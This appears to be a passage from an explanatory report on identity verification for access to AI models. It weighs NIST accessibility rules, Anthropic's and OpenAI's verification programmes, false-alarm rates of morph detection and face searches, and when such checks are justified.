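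Identity checks also shut people out. NIST lists homeless people, people with disabilities, older people and victims of identity theft among those who may need another way to prove who they are. Its guidelines allow a code sent by post or a face comparison by a trained person instead of automated face recognition, and recommend having staff who can handle exceptions. They also require that face recognition's error rate for any demographic group be no more than 25% above the overall rate.

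Anthropic gives users several attempts and an appeal form, but its help page describes no route for someone without a government photo ID. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification. OpenAI also removed some Daybreak Blue members' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

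Anthropic refuses mobile driving licences and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a picture of a licence on a phone screen is easy to fake unless the company can check the signature behind it. Accepting mobile licences would help some people and could give Anthropic signed data to verify. *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US government's login service now accepts them.

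Stronger checks against morphs would add to these burdens. If a company checked 100,000 honest users, a morph detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 of them. The company could also search each new selfie against the faces of everyone it has verified or banned, which might reveal the partner returning under another name. At NIST's limit of one false alarm per 1,000 searches, this would wrongly flag up to 100 of the honest users, and NIST requires a person to review each case before the company rejects anyone. The company would also have to store users' faces permanently.

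Identity checks are easiest to justify despite these drawbacks when someone could do serious harm with a single account, as with models that help find and exploit security flaws. A company can limit such checks to a small group, and professionals who need the access may tolerate the intrusion. Checks are much harder to justify for ordinary chatbot use, because the company would collect far more faces and IDs, and a determined abuser could still borrow an account.
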